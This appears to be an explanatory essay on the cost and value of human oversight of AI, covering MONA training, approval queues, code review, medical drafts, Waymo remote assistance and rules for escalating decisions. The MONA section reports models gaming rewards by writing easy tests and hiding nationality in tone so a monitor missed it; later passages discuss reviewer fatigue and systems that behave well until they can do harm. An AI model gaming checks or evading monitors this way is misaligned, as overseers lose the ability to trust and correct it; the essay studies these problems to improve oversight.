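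Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that few studies had tested these aids on errors that mislead people. Finding a flaw that a model has learned to hide may be very different from finding an ordinary bug. To test a critic properly, researchers would have to include these hidden flaws and measure how often people decide correctly with the critic's help.

Christiano expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, according to Patel's 2026 interview *Paul Christiano*.

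### Rewarding only steps that a supervisor endorses

Another approach is to train an AI so that it has less reason to develop plans that people can't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their method "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval." Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step partly for what it makes possible later, so a model can learn an early step that seems pointless or harmless but sets up a high score. MONA scores each step separately:

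score = immediate reward + the supervisor's estimate of how much the step will help later.

The supervisor gives this estimate without seeing how the step turns out. The AI can still learn to make long-term plans, but only by taking steps that the supervisor expects to be useful.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned a reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they were thorough, and then for code that passed them. The table below uses invented numbers to show how the two kinds of training differ.

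| First step | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the code | Ordinary total | MONA score for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write thorough tests | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Write very easy tests | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training favors a model that writes easy tests for its own code. MONA favors easy and harder tests equally, so the model has no incentive to write easy ones. In the experiment, the model with ordinary training earned more reward, but the one trained with MONA wrote code that did better on separate tests neither model had seen.

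Farquhar and colleagues also had a model review invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality, then decide using only the rewritten version. With ordinary training, it learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost none. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

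The method depends on keeping real results out of the supervisor's estimate. When the researchers based the estimate on what happened after a fixed model finished the job, the smuggling returned. This is awkward because people normally improve their judgment by seeing how things turn out.

MONA also leaves the AI with an incentive to make each step look good to the supervisor, so it can't prevent flattery or a misleading argument for a single proposal. Drexler's conditional scoring, by contrast, removes the reward for winning acceptance but still rewards the predicted results of a plan that people may not understand. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the supervisor can judge accurately. A supervisor who can't judge even small steps would need other help, such as a critic.

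MONA can also make it harder for a system to learn good actions that its supervisors don't recognize as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. A supervisor scoring the move in advance would probably have given it a low score, so a program trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they considered the risks from those systems limited. They developed it for systems well beyond human ability, whose developers would have to give up some good actions to avoid harmful ones that nobody could recognize in time.

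## What does waiting for a human decision cost?

Critics and debates can help people judge a proposal, but they take time, and the AI's work often stops until the person has decided. Waiting adds to the delay before each decision (latency) and can limit how many decisions people make in an hour (throughput). A company can make up for some of the delay by giving its agents other work while they wait, but the limit on throughput remains until it adds reviewers or reviews less.

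*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes measuring "time-to-authorized-action," the time from the start of a task until the system has an action that someone has approved or that falls within limits people approved in advance. For instance, a travel assistant might find a new flight in ten seconds, then wait two hours for a manager to accept the fare. An assistant that found the flight in one second would cut only nine seconds from the total.

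### A ceiling on speed

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much faster a process can get when one part doesn't speed up. Suppose a task takes 10 hours, including 1 hour of human review, and an AI does the other 9 hours of work s times faster. The task then takes 9/s + 1 hours.

| AI's speed on the other 9 hours | Total time | Overall speedup | Review as a share of the total |
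|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 10 hours | 1 | 10% |
| 3 times faster | 4 hours | 2.5 | 25% |
| 9 times faster | 2 hours | 5 | 50% |
| 90 times faster | 1.1 hours | 9.1 | 91% |
| Instant | 1 hour | 10 | 100% |

The task can never run more than 10 times faster, however fast the AI becomes. Once the AI is 90 times faster, speeding it up further can save at most six minutes, while halving the review would save 30. A company therefore gains more from cutting the review as the AI improves.

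Amdahl's law applies to one task at a time. Someone supervising several agents can review one agent's work while the others continue. But if each task needs an hour of review, one person can review at most eight tasks in an eight-hour day, however many agents there are. And if the AI's work is unfamiliar and takes two hours to review, the maximum speedup falls from tenfold to fivefold.

### How a queue builds up

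Requests for approval can also arrive while the reviewer is busy with earlier ones. Suppose a person takes one minute on average to decide a request, and so can decide 60 an hour. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, some decisions take longer than others, and the average time from request to answer, in hours, is

1 / (decisions possible per hour − requests per hour).

| Requests per hour | Share of the time the person is busy | Average time to an answer | Average number of unanswered requests |
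|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes | 9 |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour | 59 |

Going from 54 requests an hour to 59 adds 9% to the work but makes the average wait six times as long. At 60 or more, the queue keeps growing. In this model, requests keep coming however long the queue is. Agents that stop work until they get an answer would send fewer requests, which would keep the queue shorter, but they would be idle while they waited.

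At 59 requests an hour, adding a second reviewer would cut the average time to an answer from an hour to about 80 seconds. Each reviewer would then be busy only half the time, which may look wasteful to whoever pays them. It would be cheaper to have one reviewer work faster. Spending 50 seconds on each request instead of 60 would bring the average below five minutes, but the reviewer might miss a problem they would have noticed with the extra ten seconds.

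### Ten thousand actions by a coding agent

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative tally of 10,000 actions that the coding agent Codex took inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no permission. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. With automated review, a second model approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

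The tally doesn't include how long users take to answer, so the table below assumes two different times.

| Average wait for an answer | Total for 720 requests | Total for 3 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 6 hours | 1.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 60 hours | 15 minutes |

A user watching the screen might answer in 30 seconds, and one busy with something else might take five minutes. If each action took ten seconds to run, all 10,000 would take about 28 hours. Waiting for answers would add about a fifth to that time at 30 seconds each and more than triple it at five minutes each. A single request that arrives after the user goes to bed can also stop the work until morning.

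These totals leave out the time the reviewing model takes, which matters if the model is slow. The tally also can't show whether a careful person would have refused some of the 713 actions the model approved.

Long waits can also reduce safety. Trębacz and colleagues found that frustrated Codex users, like many Claude Code users, turn off the limits or write overly broad rules. Asking for approval 720 times may therefore lead to less review than asking 20 times.

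### From advice to control in Google's data centers

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended how to run the cooling equipment in Google's data centers. Human operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned from the system, for example that it was better to spread the cooling load across more equipment. But they complained that following its advice took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar energy savings without the manual work.

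By August 2018, the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centers. It repeated the same steps every five minutes.

1. It collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system dropped actions it had low confidence in and any that broke safety limits set by the operators. From the rest, it chose the ones that would use the least energy.
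4. The data center's own control system checked the instructions against a second set of limits, then carried them out.

A five-minute cycle means 288 decisions a day. An operator who spent three minutes approving and entering each one would need more than 14 hours a day.

The operators no longer chose individual actions, but they still set the limits and could turn off AI control at any time, which returned control to ordinary automatic rules. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system was designed to switch to a neutral state. Because people no longer approved each action, Google had to be more cautious about what the system could do. It restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, which gave up some possible energy savings.

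Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30% better nine months later. That improvement doesn't show how much energy was wasted by requiring operators' approval, because the AI's training data also grew from about 12 million to more than 80 million examples over the same period. Gamble and Gao also don't compare direct control with operators following the AI's advice. Direct control more clearly saved labor. Cooling suits direct control unusually well, because sensors measure the results and a conventional system can take over.

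### Do developers get more done without approvals?

Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted Claude Code's auto mode, developers who use it ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they take effect. Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison. The developers who turned on auto mode may already have been shipping more than their colleagues, which could account for some or all of the difference.

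A study of AI coding tools in general shows that this worry is realistic. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted to double output with AI. Before they started using AI, the early adopters produced nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other developers.

He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output with that developer's earlier output, and used coworkers' output to adjust for changes that affected everyone. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached roughly 1.5 times the earlier level as use accumulated. Without these adjustments, output per developer grew 2.09 times. The true effect of AI could lie anywhere between the 1.5 and 2.09 figures, because AI may also have caused some of the growth shared by all developers.

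### When code review becomes the bottleneck

At the same company, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The company kept up mainly by giving more of the reviewing to software.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
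| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |

Meanwhile, humans still approved about half of all pull requests without comment. Each month, the typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before but silently approved twice as many. Reviewers with twice the work probably read less closely, though a silent approval can follow a careful reading.

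Changes labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to completion than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received more comments but no more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers spent longer discussing them.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many quick fixes. These measures can miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain years later. Still, the company cut human review substantially without obvious damage during the study, which makes it harder to persuade a manager to pay for more reviewers.

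In interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one developer estimated that they could produce five pull requests a day if they didn't have to answer reviewers and resubmit code. Another complained that people in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review." Reviewers also saw the same mistakes return because it was hard to get code authors and their agents to learn from earlier feedback. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, describes the bottleneck moving from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

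Part of the delay is work for the person who submitted the change. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a Google estimate that the average change takes about 60 minutes of its author's active attention between being sent for review and being submitted. Writing the code faster with AI doesn't remove that hour, though AI can shorten it by drafting edits in response to reviewers' comments. The paper also cites data from real coding sessions in which only 44% of agent-produced code ended up in the saved version. Counting the lines an agent generates therefore overstates how much work it has saved.

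The burden depends partly on which agent wrote the code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five coding agents and finds large differences in how long their pull requests spend in review and how often developers later undo them. Pull requests from GitHub's Copilot need several human reviews each. A company could therefore reduce its reviewers' work somewhat by switching agents, without removing any approvals.

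### Do AI drafts save doctors time?

Doctors who use AI to draft replies to patients have a similar problem, since they have to read each draft before sending it. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) studied 122 doctors in 2023, of whom 52 volunteered to receive drafts and 70 served as a comparison. With drafts, doctors spent 21.8% longer reading before they started to reply. Time spent replying fell by 5.9%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the replies were 17.9% longer.

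For a message that previously took 26 seconds to read and 70 seconds to answer, these changes add about six seconds of reading and save about four seconds of writing. The doctors saved no time overall, although patients got longer answers.

In a later hospital study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the AI's draft in 58% of cases and wrote faster when they kept a good part of it. But they took longer to read before acting, so their total time in the inbox was about the same. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent measured time savings across 35 studies of AI drafts published between 2023 and 2025.

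Drafts can help even when they don't save time. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* reports that clinicians in the hospital trial by Garcia and colleagues felt less burdened and less emotionally exhausted, although their reading and writing times didn't change. Editing may be less tiring than writing from scratch. These studies used models much weaker than today's, and better drafts should need less editing. But doctors would still have to read them, and drafts can't save much time on a message that takes a minute to answer by hand.

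### Longer tasks and the price of a check

Longer tasks leave more room for savings. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research group METR, measures AI agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and coauthors (2025) put the best models' horizon at around 50 minutes in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers by November 2026.

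How much human review limits the speedup from AI depends on how checking time grows with task length. Suppose a person always needs one hour to check the result. By Amdahl's law, an AI that did the work instantly could speed up a 50-minute task by at most 1.8 times and a 27-hour task by at most 28 times, counting the time for the check. If a person instead needs one minute of checking for every ten minutes of work, the maximum speedup is 11 times for both tasks. A good automatic test can keep the check short, but if a reviewer has to read every line, longer tasks don't raise the maximum speedup.

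An agent also fails half the tasks at its 50% horizon, so someone has to check which ones failed. The tasks in METR's tests may be easier to delegate than ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If Naam is right, people at these companies have to check the AI's work far more often than the projections imply.

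### Why competition favors systems that act

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that these costs will push people out of decisions wherever there is competition. His clearest example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the delay in each trade, speeding up everything else can at most double the firm's speed, a limit that doesn't apply to a rival with no person in the process.

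As AI improves, the person causes a growing share of the remaining delay, and perhaps of the errors. A firm may then prefer an AI that is worse than the person in some respects but much faster or cheaper. The people who stay can also lose their skills, like drivers who always follow GPS directions. Their checks then become less useful, which gives the firm another reason to drop them.

Gwern adds that customers mostly want results, not advice. People use a navigation app because they want to be somewhere else, and many would rather not drive at all.

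Removing people from the process can be expensive too. In 2012, faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. According to Gwern, no firm in that business could keep many people in the process and stay profitable, so when something went wrong, Knight had trouble finding the problem before the losses mounted.

His second argument is that systems able to act also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to work on a problem. An agent can always just give advice, so if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, it should never do worse than a system that can only advise.

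This second argument is weaker against options-based deployment than against AI that may take no actions at all. Many of Gwern's examples are actions inside the computer, such as deciding which part of an image to examine closely. A planner can do all of that, and run thousands of simulations, while still waiting for a person's approval before it changes anything outside the computer. The argument is stronger when a system must learn by trying things in the real world, as a robot might, because approval would then slow down every trial. The claim that an agent never does worse also covers only task performance, so a buyer worried about accidents may still want a system that cannot act.

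So far, the market has mostly gone the way Gwern predicted. Eleven years after Karnofsky proposed tool AI, a commenter in the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* judged that Gwern was winning, because companies were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could. Claude Code's later switch to auto mode by default fits that judgment. Karnofsky was right that developers could build software that waits for a person, but many users chose not to wait, as Gwern predicted.

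### When picking moves stopped helping in chess

In advanced chess, each player is a person assisted by a chess program. Gwern describes how the person's role shrank. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the programs did most of the playing, and even people who weren't grandmasters added a great deal by picking among the moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People's remaining job was mostly to prepare opening moves before the game.

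There is independent evidence that people once helped. Althöfer's teams, which combined programs with a human chooser, were successful. In 2005, two American amateurs won an online tournament open to any mix of people and computers, beating grandmasters who also had programs.

The evidence that people later stopped helping is weaker. Gwern gives an approximate date and describes how games were lost, but doesn't compare the same program's results with and without a person. His account fits Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's finding that adding a person to an AI that was better than the person tended to make the results worse.

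Rare slips can cancel out a person's contribution. If a player clicks on the wrong square once in 1,000 moves, about 4% of 40-move games will contain such a mistake, and it can decide a game that two strong programs would otherwise draw. To be worth including, the person has to find improvements more often than they make these mistakes, in positions where the program is already very hard to improve on.

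Human choosers are at a particular disadvantage in chess because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and the program has the complete rules. But managers choosing a factory design may care about things the AI has no information about, such as a promise to the neighbors. They could therefore still be needed to make the choice even if the AI were better than they are at every engineering question.

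### Where people can afford to wait

The pressure to remove people is weak when decisions are few and the rest of the work is slow. If a factory takes two years to build, a week spent choosing the design adds about 1% to the schedule. Making that choice in a second instead would hardly help the company compete.

It is also weak when the AI's work is hard to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company that let such a system act alone would get bad results sooner. This protection may not last, since developers are trying to improve models at these tasks.

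Rules that apply to every competitor can remove the disadvantage of waiting. If the law requires a doctor's signature on every prescription, no clinic can attract patients by skipping it. The rule works less well if patients can order from a country that doesn't require a signature.

Gwern accepts that regulation and unusual situations can slow the move to agents, as can fear of rare disasters or of failures that hit many systems at once, such as a hacker taking over a whole fleet of drones. He expects the pressure to adopt agents to continue anyway. But even companies that sell automatic approval make exceptions where one mistake could do far more harm than the delay. Anthropic, for example, still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

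## Which decisions should be sent to a person?

Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand is one way to spend a limited supply of human attention. A more exact rule compares what a review is likely to save with what it costs. Asking a person is worthwhile when

chance of harm × size of the loss × chance that the person catches it > cost of asking.

Suppose an agent's action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10,000 loss, and a review costs $1 of someone's time. Without a review, the action loses $10 on average. If reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, a review prevents $1.36 of that loss, which is barely more than it costs. If they catch 90%, it prevents $9. A review costs more than it saves if the catch rate is below 10%. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests caught about 5%, so each of their reviews would prevent only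 about 50 cents of loss.

The cost of asking also includes the agent's waiting time and any good work the reviewer blocks. If reviewers refuse 2% of harmless actions and each refusal wastes $20 of work, every review costs another 40 cents on average. That turns the 36-cent gain at a 13.6% catch rate into a loss of about 4 cents.

The same reasoning applies to questions about what a user wants. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats an agent's decision to ask as a value-of-information problem, an idea it traces to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). Asking is worthwhile only if the answer might change what the agent does.

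### Quick checks and full checks

A review can also be short or long. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs. Looking up one line took 3 minutes, looking up all nine took 27, and each missed error meant 10 hours lost. The reviewer caught 32% of faulty briefs with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. If 5% of briefs contain an error, the average loss without review is 30 minutes per brief, and the three review lengths compare as follows.

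| Lines looked up | Loss prevented | Time spent | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 minutes | 3 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| 3 | 14.4 minutes | 9 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| 9 | 30 minutes | 27 minutes | 3 minutes |

The quickest check, a single lookup, saves the most because the reviewer could apparently tell which line looked doubtful. By these figures, a full check is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error, while a single lookup is worthwhile above about 1.6%. The AI reviewer still chose the full check in 54% of reviews at the 5% error rate. The catch rates come from only 25 faulty briefs for each number of lookups, and people might check differently from the AI reviewer.

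### Why asking less often can catch more

The rule treats the catch rate as fixed, but approval fatigue can lower it as the number of requests grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore argues that a program that sends a reviewer five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A tired person who reviews all of them and catches 5% of the harmful ones stops one every two days. If a filter instead sends the person only the 100 riskiest-looking actions, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones, they will stop more harmful actions if they catch more than 6.25% of those 8. At 17%, the rate for Anthropic's testers early in a session, they would stop about 1.4 a day. Harmful actions also rise from 1% to 8% of what the person reviews, which may keep them more alert. But the two harmful actions that the filter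 missed go ahead unreviewed.

The filter's mistakes also use up reviewers' attention. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. It also isn't always clear what counts as a mistake. Reviewers who labeled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately about the risk.

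### Disasters with unknown odds

The rule requires the probability of an accident, which nobody knows for the worst accidents. If an action could cause a $1 billion loss, a review with a 13.6% catch rate is worth $136 when the chance of that loss is one in a million, but 14 cents when it is one in a billion.

Experience can't easily show which figure is right. After 10,000 runs without a disaster, the true chance of one per run could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a disaster. Even then, the record would provide little evidence about new circumstances, or about a system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do harm.

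Averages can also mislead when a loss is too large to recover from, since a bankrupt company can't make up the money on its next thousand actions. Designers can instead list actions, such as deleting backups, that always need approval, however unlikely harm seems. If reviewers would probably miss the danger anyway, removing the agent's ability to take the action is safer.

### Approving the plan

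Approving a plan replaces many separate approvals with one, at the point when changing direction is cheapest.

Approving a plan controls the later steps only if the plan sets limits that software can enforce. If a person approves "Book a refundable room in Lisbon for under $900", a travel assistant can compare hundreds of offers on its own, but it has to ask the person again if only nonrefundable rooms are left. A plan that just says "Arrange accommodation" lets the assistant choose the location, price and refund terms itself.

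A good plan can still go wrong while the agent carries it out. If each of 30 steps has a 2% chance of error, about 45% of jobs will contain at least one. When the user checks only at the end, an early error can force the agent to redo nearly everything. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that spaces out checks to minimize the expected total time, including the time to find errors, correct them and redo the work.

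In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 48 people supervised agents and fixed their mistakes. Tasks took 13.54% less time with intermediate checks than with one check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the intermediate checks. The experiment didn't test approval of every step, but a participant in an earlier part of the study said they would rather do the job themselves than check each step. The researchers developed the method for agents that failed most long tasks, so today's more reliable agents should need fewer checks.

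### Sorting by what people can undo

Another method sorts decisions by the action instead of the plan. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for actions that are irreversible or unfamiliar, have a large impact, affect people outside the organization, or come from a system with low confidence. Reversibility and reach are enough to sort many everyday cases.

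| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only the user's work | Edit a file that has saved earlier versions: no approval | Delete the only copy of a folder: approval |
| Affects many people | Change the opening hours on a website: approval, or a check soon afterward | Email every customer: approval |

An action is reversible only if someone notices the problem in time. Wrong opening hours take seconds to correct, but the correction doesn't help customers who have already made the trip. Harmless-looking steps can also add up to something irreversible, as in the invoice scenario that Hossain and colleagues tested.

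*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends limiting each reviewer's workload. An organization would track how long requests wait, how quickly reviewers approve them and how many planted errors reviewers catch. If there are too many requests, the organization should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

### Letting the system ask when it is unsure

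Feng and colleagues leave open when an agent should consult its user. The simplest rule is a confidence threshold, where the system acts if it is at least, say, 90% sure and asks otherwise. Handing a difficult case to a person helps only if the person would decide better than the system.

*Learning to defer* is a group of machine-learning methods that take this into account. Developers train the system on past cases that include both the right answer and a human expert's answer. The system learns to estimate whether it or the expert is more likely to be right about a new case. The figures below are invented.

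| Type of case | Chance the AI is right | Chance the person is right | More accurate choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and clear | 97% | 92% | AI |
| Rare, but familiar to the expert | 60% | 85% | Person |
| Hard for both | 55% | 50% | AI |

A 90% confidence threshold would send the last case to the person, who would give a slightly worse answer. Ordering another test or finding a specialist might make more sense.

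*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also accounts for how much work the person has already done, and lets designers set a minimum and maximum workload. These methods need records of experts' past answers, which hospitals may have but a company choosing its first AI-designed factory does not. The analysis in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) doesn't cover experts who change their behavior or aren't always available.

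A system won't refer a decision to a person when it is confidently wrong or hiding something, so designers still need a fixed list of actions that require approval.

When several agents share one person, it also matters when they ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that need answers at the same time. One is building a sales report and asks which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout page and asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Either agent could search old records for the answer or work on other parts of its job.

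Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 40% chance of success. After three failures, the fourth has only a 17% chance, because the records probably don't contain the answer.

Wang and colleagues show that an agent's uncertainty is not enough to decide when it should ask. An agent with plenty of other work may benefit from asking early, because the person can answer while the agent does that work. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the others waiting. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other, and in 864 simulated cases it cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct.

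### Reviewing in batches

If people can undo an agent's actions, they can review many of them together afterward. An agent might reorganize 500 product pages overnight and leave a list of changes to review in the morning. The reviewer avoids 500 interruptions and can spot a page that looks different from the rest.

This is still options-based deployment if the agent works on a private copy and publishes nothing until someone approves the batch. If the pages are already public, the reviewer can only limit the damage.

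Reviewers often check just a sample. If 10 of the 500 changes are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If the reviewer notices only half of the errors in the sample, the chance of finding any falls to about 40%. Sampling can show that an agent makes frequent mistakes, but it will probably miss a single disastrous one.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) objects that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone, and argues for supervision while the agent works. A log of the agent's steps would help a later reviewer somewhat. The review also has to happen while the action can still be undone, for example before the system permanently erases deleted files.

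### A medical AI that cannot give advice

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, a version of Google's medical chatbot. The design Google tested has a single approval step, just before the patient receives medical advice.

1. The AI asks the patient about symptoms and medical history in a text conversation.
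2. A second AI agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or treatment advice for that patient.
3. The system writes up the case, with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient.
4. A doctor reads the case later, edits the documents, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The doctor doesn't have to be present during the conversation and can review cases whenever they have time. In a trial with 60 simulated cases, reviewing a case took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

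For comparison, early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants took histories under the same restrictions. The AI's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the doctors and 63.3% for the other group. The comparison probably understates what clinicians can do, since they don't normally have to avoid giving advice. The AI gave individual medical advice, which the restrictions prohibited, in about 10% of conversations.

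The supervising doctors approved the AI's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of cases. Their edits improved the diagnosis in 6.7% of cases and made it worse in 21.7%, so on balance their review reduced the quality of diagnosis. The doctors did make other additions, such as advice to seek more urgent care, and their approval leaves a licensed doctor responsible for the decision. But the trial is much stronger evidence that this arrangement saves doctors' time than that a doctor's approval catches the AI's errors.

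### One reader or two for a mammogram

Every case in the AMIE trial got the same kind of review, but a Swedish breast-screening trial varied the amount of review according to risk. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, according to Lund University, an AI scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

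*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

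The trial mainly tested whether AI would let more cancers go unnoticed until after the screening. The rate of such cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. Even an 18% increase would be within the 20% limit that the researchers had set beforehand.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that the trial's earlier results included a 44% cut in radiologists' reading work. If standard screening takes 200 readings for 100 women, a 44% cut leaves 112, so about 88 women would have had one reader and 12 would have had two.

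This is strong evidence that people can review less without lowering quality, because the trial was large and random assignment made the groups comparable. But the AI both sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious areas, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial also doesn't show what would happen if the lowest-risk ones had no human reader.

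### Driverless cars that ask for advice

Waymo's driverless cars make most decisions without asking anyone. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to a remote assistant, whose answer is usually advice rather than approval. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. After answering, an assistant returns to a shared pool and may help a different car next.

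In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo explains that its cars keep driving while they wait for a remote assistant's answer, and can reject the advice. An answer takes seconds on average, and the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before the answer arrives. Assistants can answer only the types of question they have trained for. Waymo and six other companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars receive help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, so it is unclear how much the cars depend on assistants.

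Seventy assistants may be enough when cars run into trouble independently. On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation. Waymo (2026) acknowledges in a filing to California's utilities regulator that its cars wait for an answer in this situation, whereas its letter describes cars that keep driving.

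At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above usual. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. Its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., though not all were at dark signals. They also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

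Waymo has since added an alert for sudden jumps in such requests and a way to notify cars that an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. A designer who bases staffing on the average number of requests will have too few people when one event makes every car send a request at once.

Three weeks later, a car made a worse decision after asking a person than it had made on its own. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone.

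The value-of-review rule counts only the harm a person prevents. In Austin, the person added a risk, so the rule should also subtract the chance that a wrong answer turns a safe action into a dangerous one. Markey's office says the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice.

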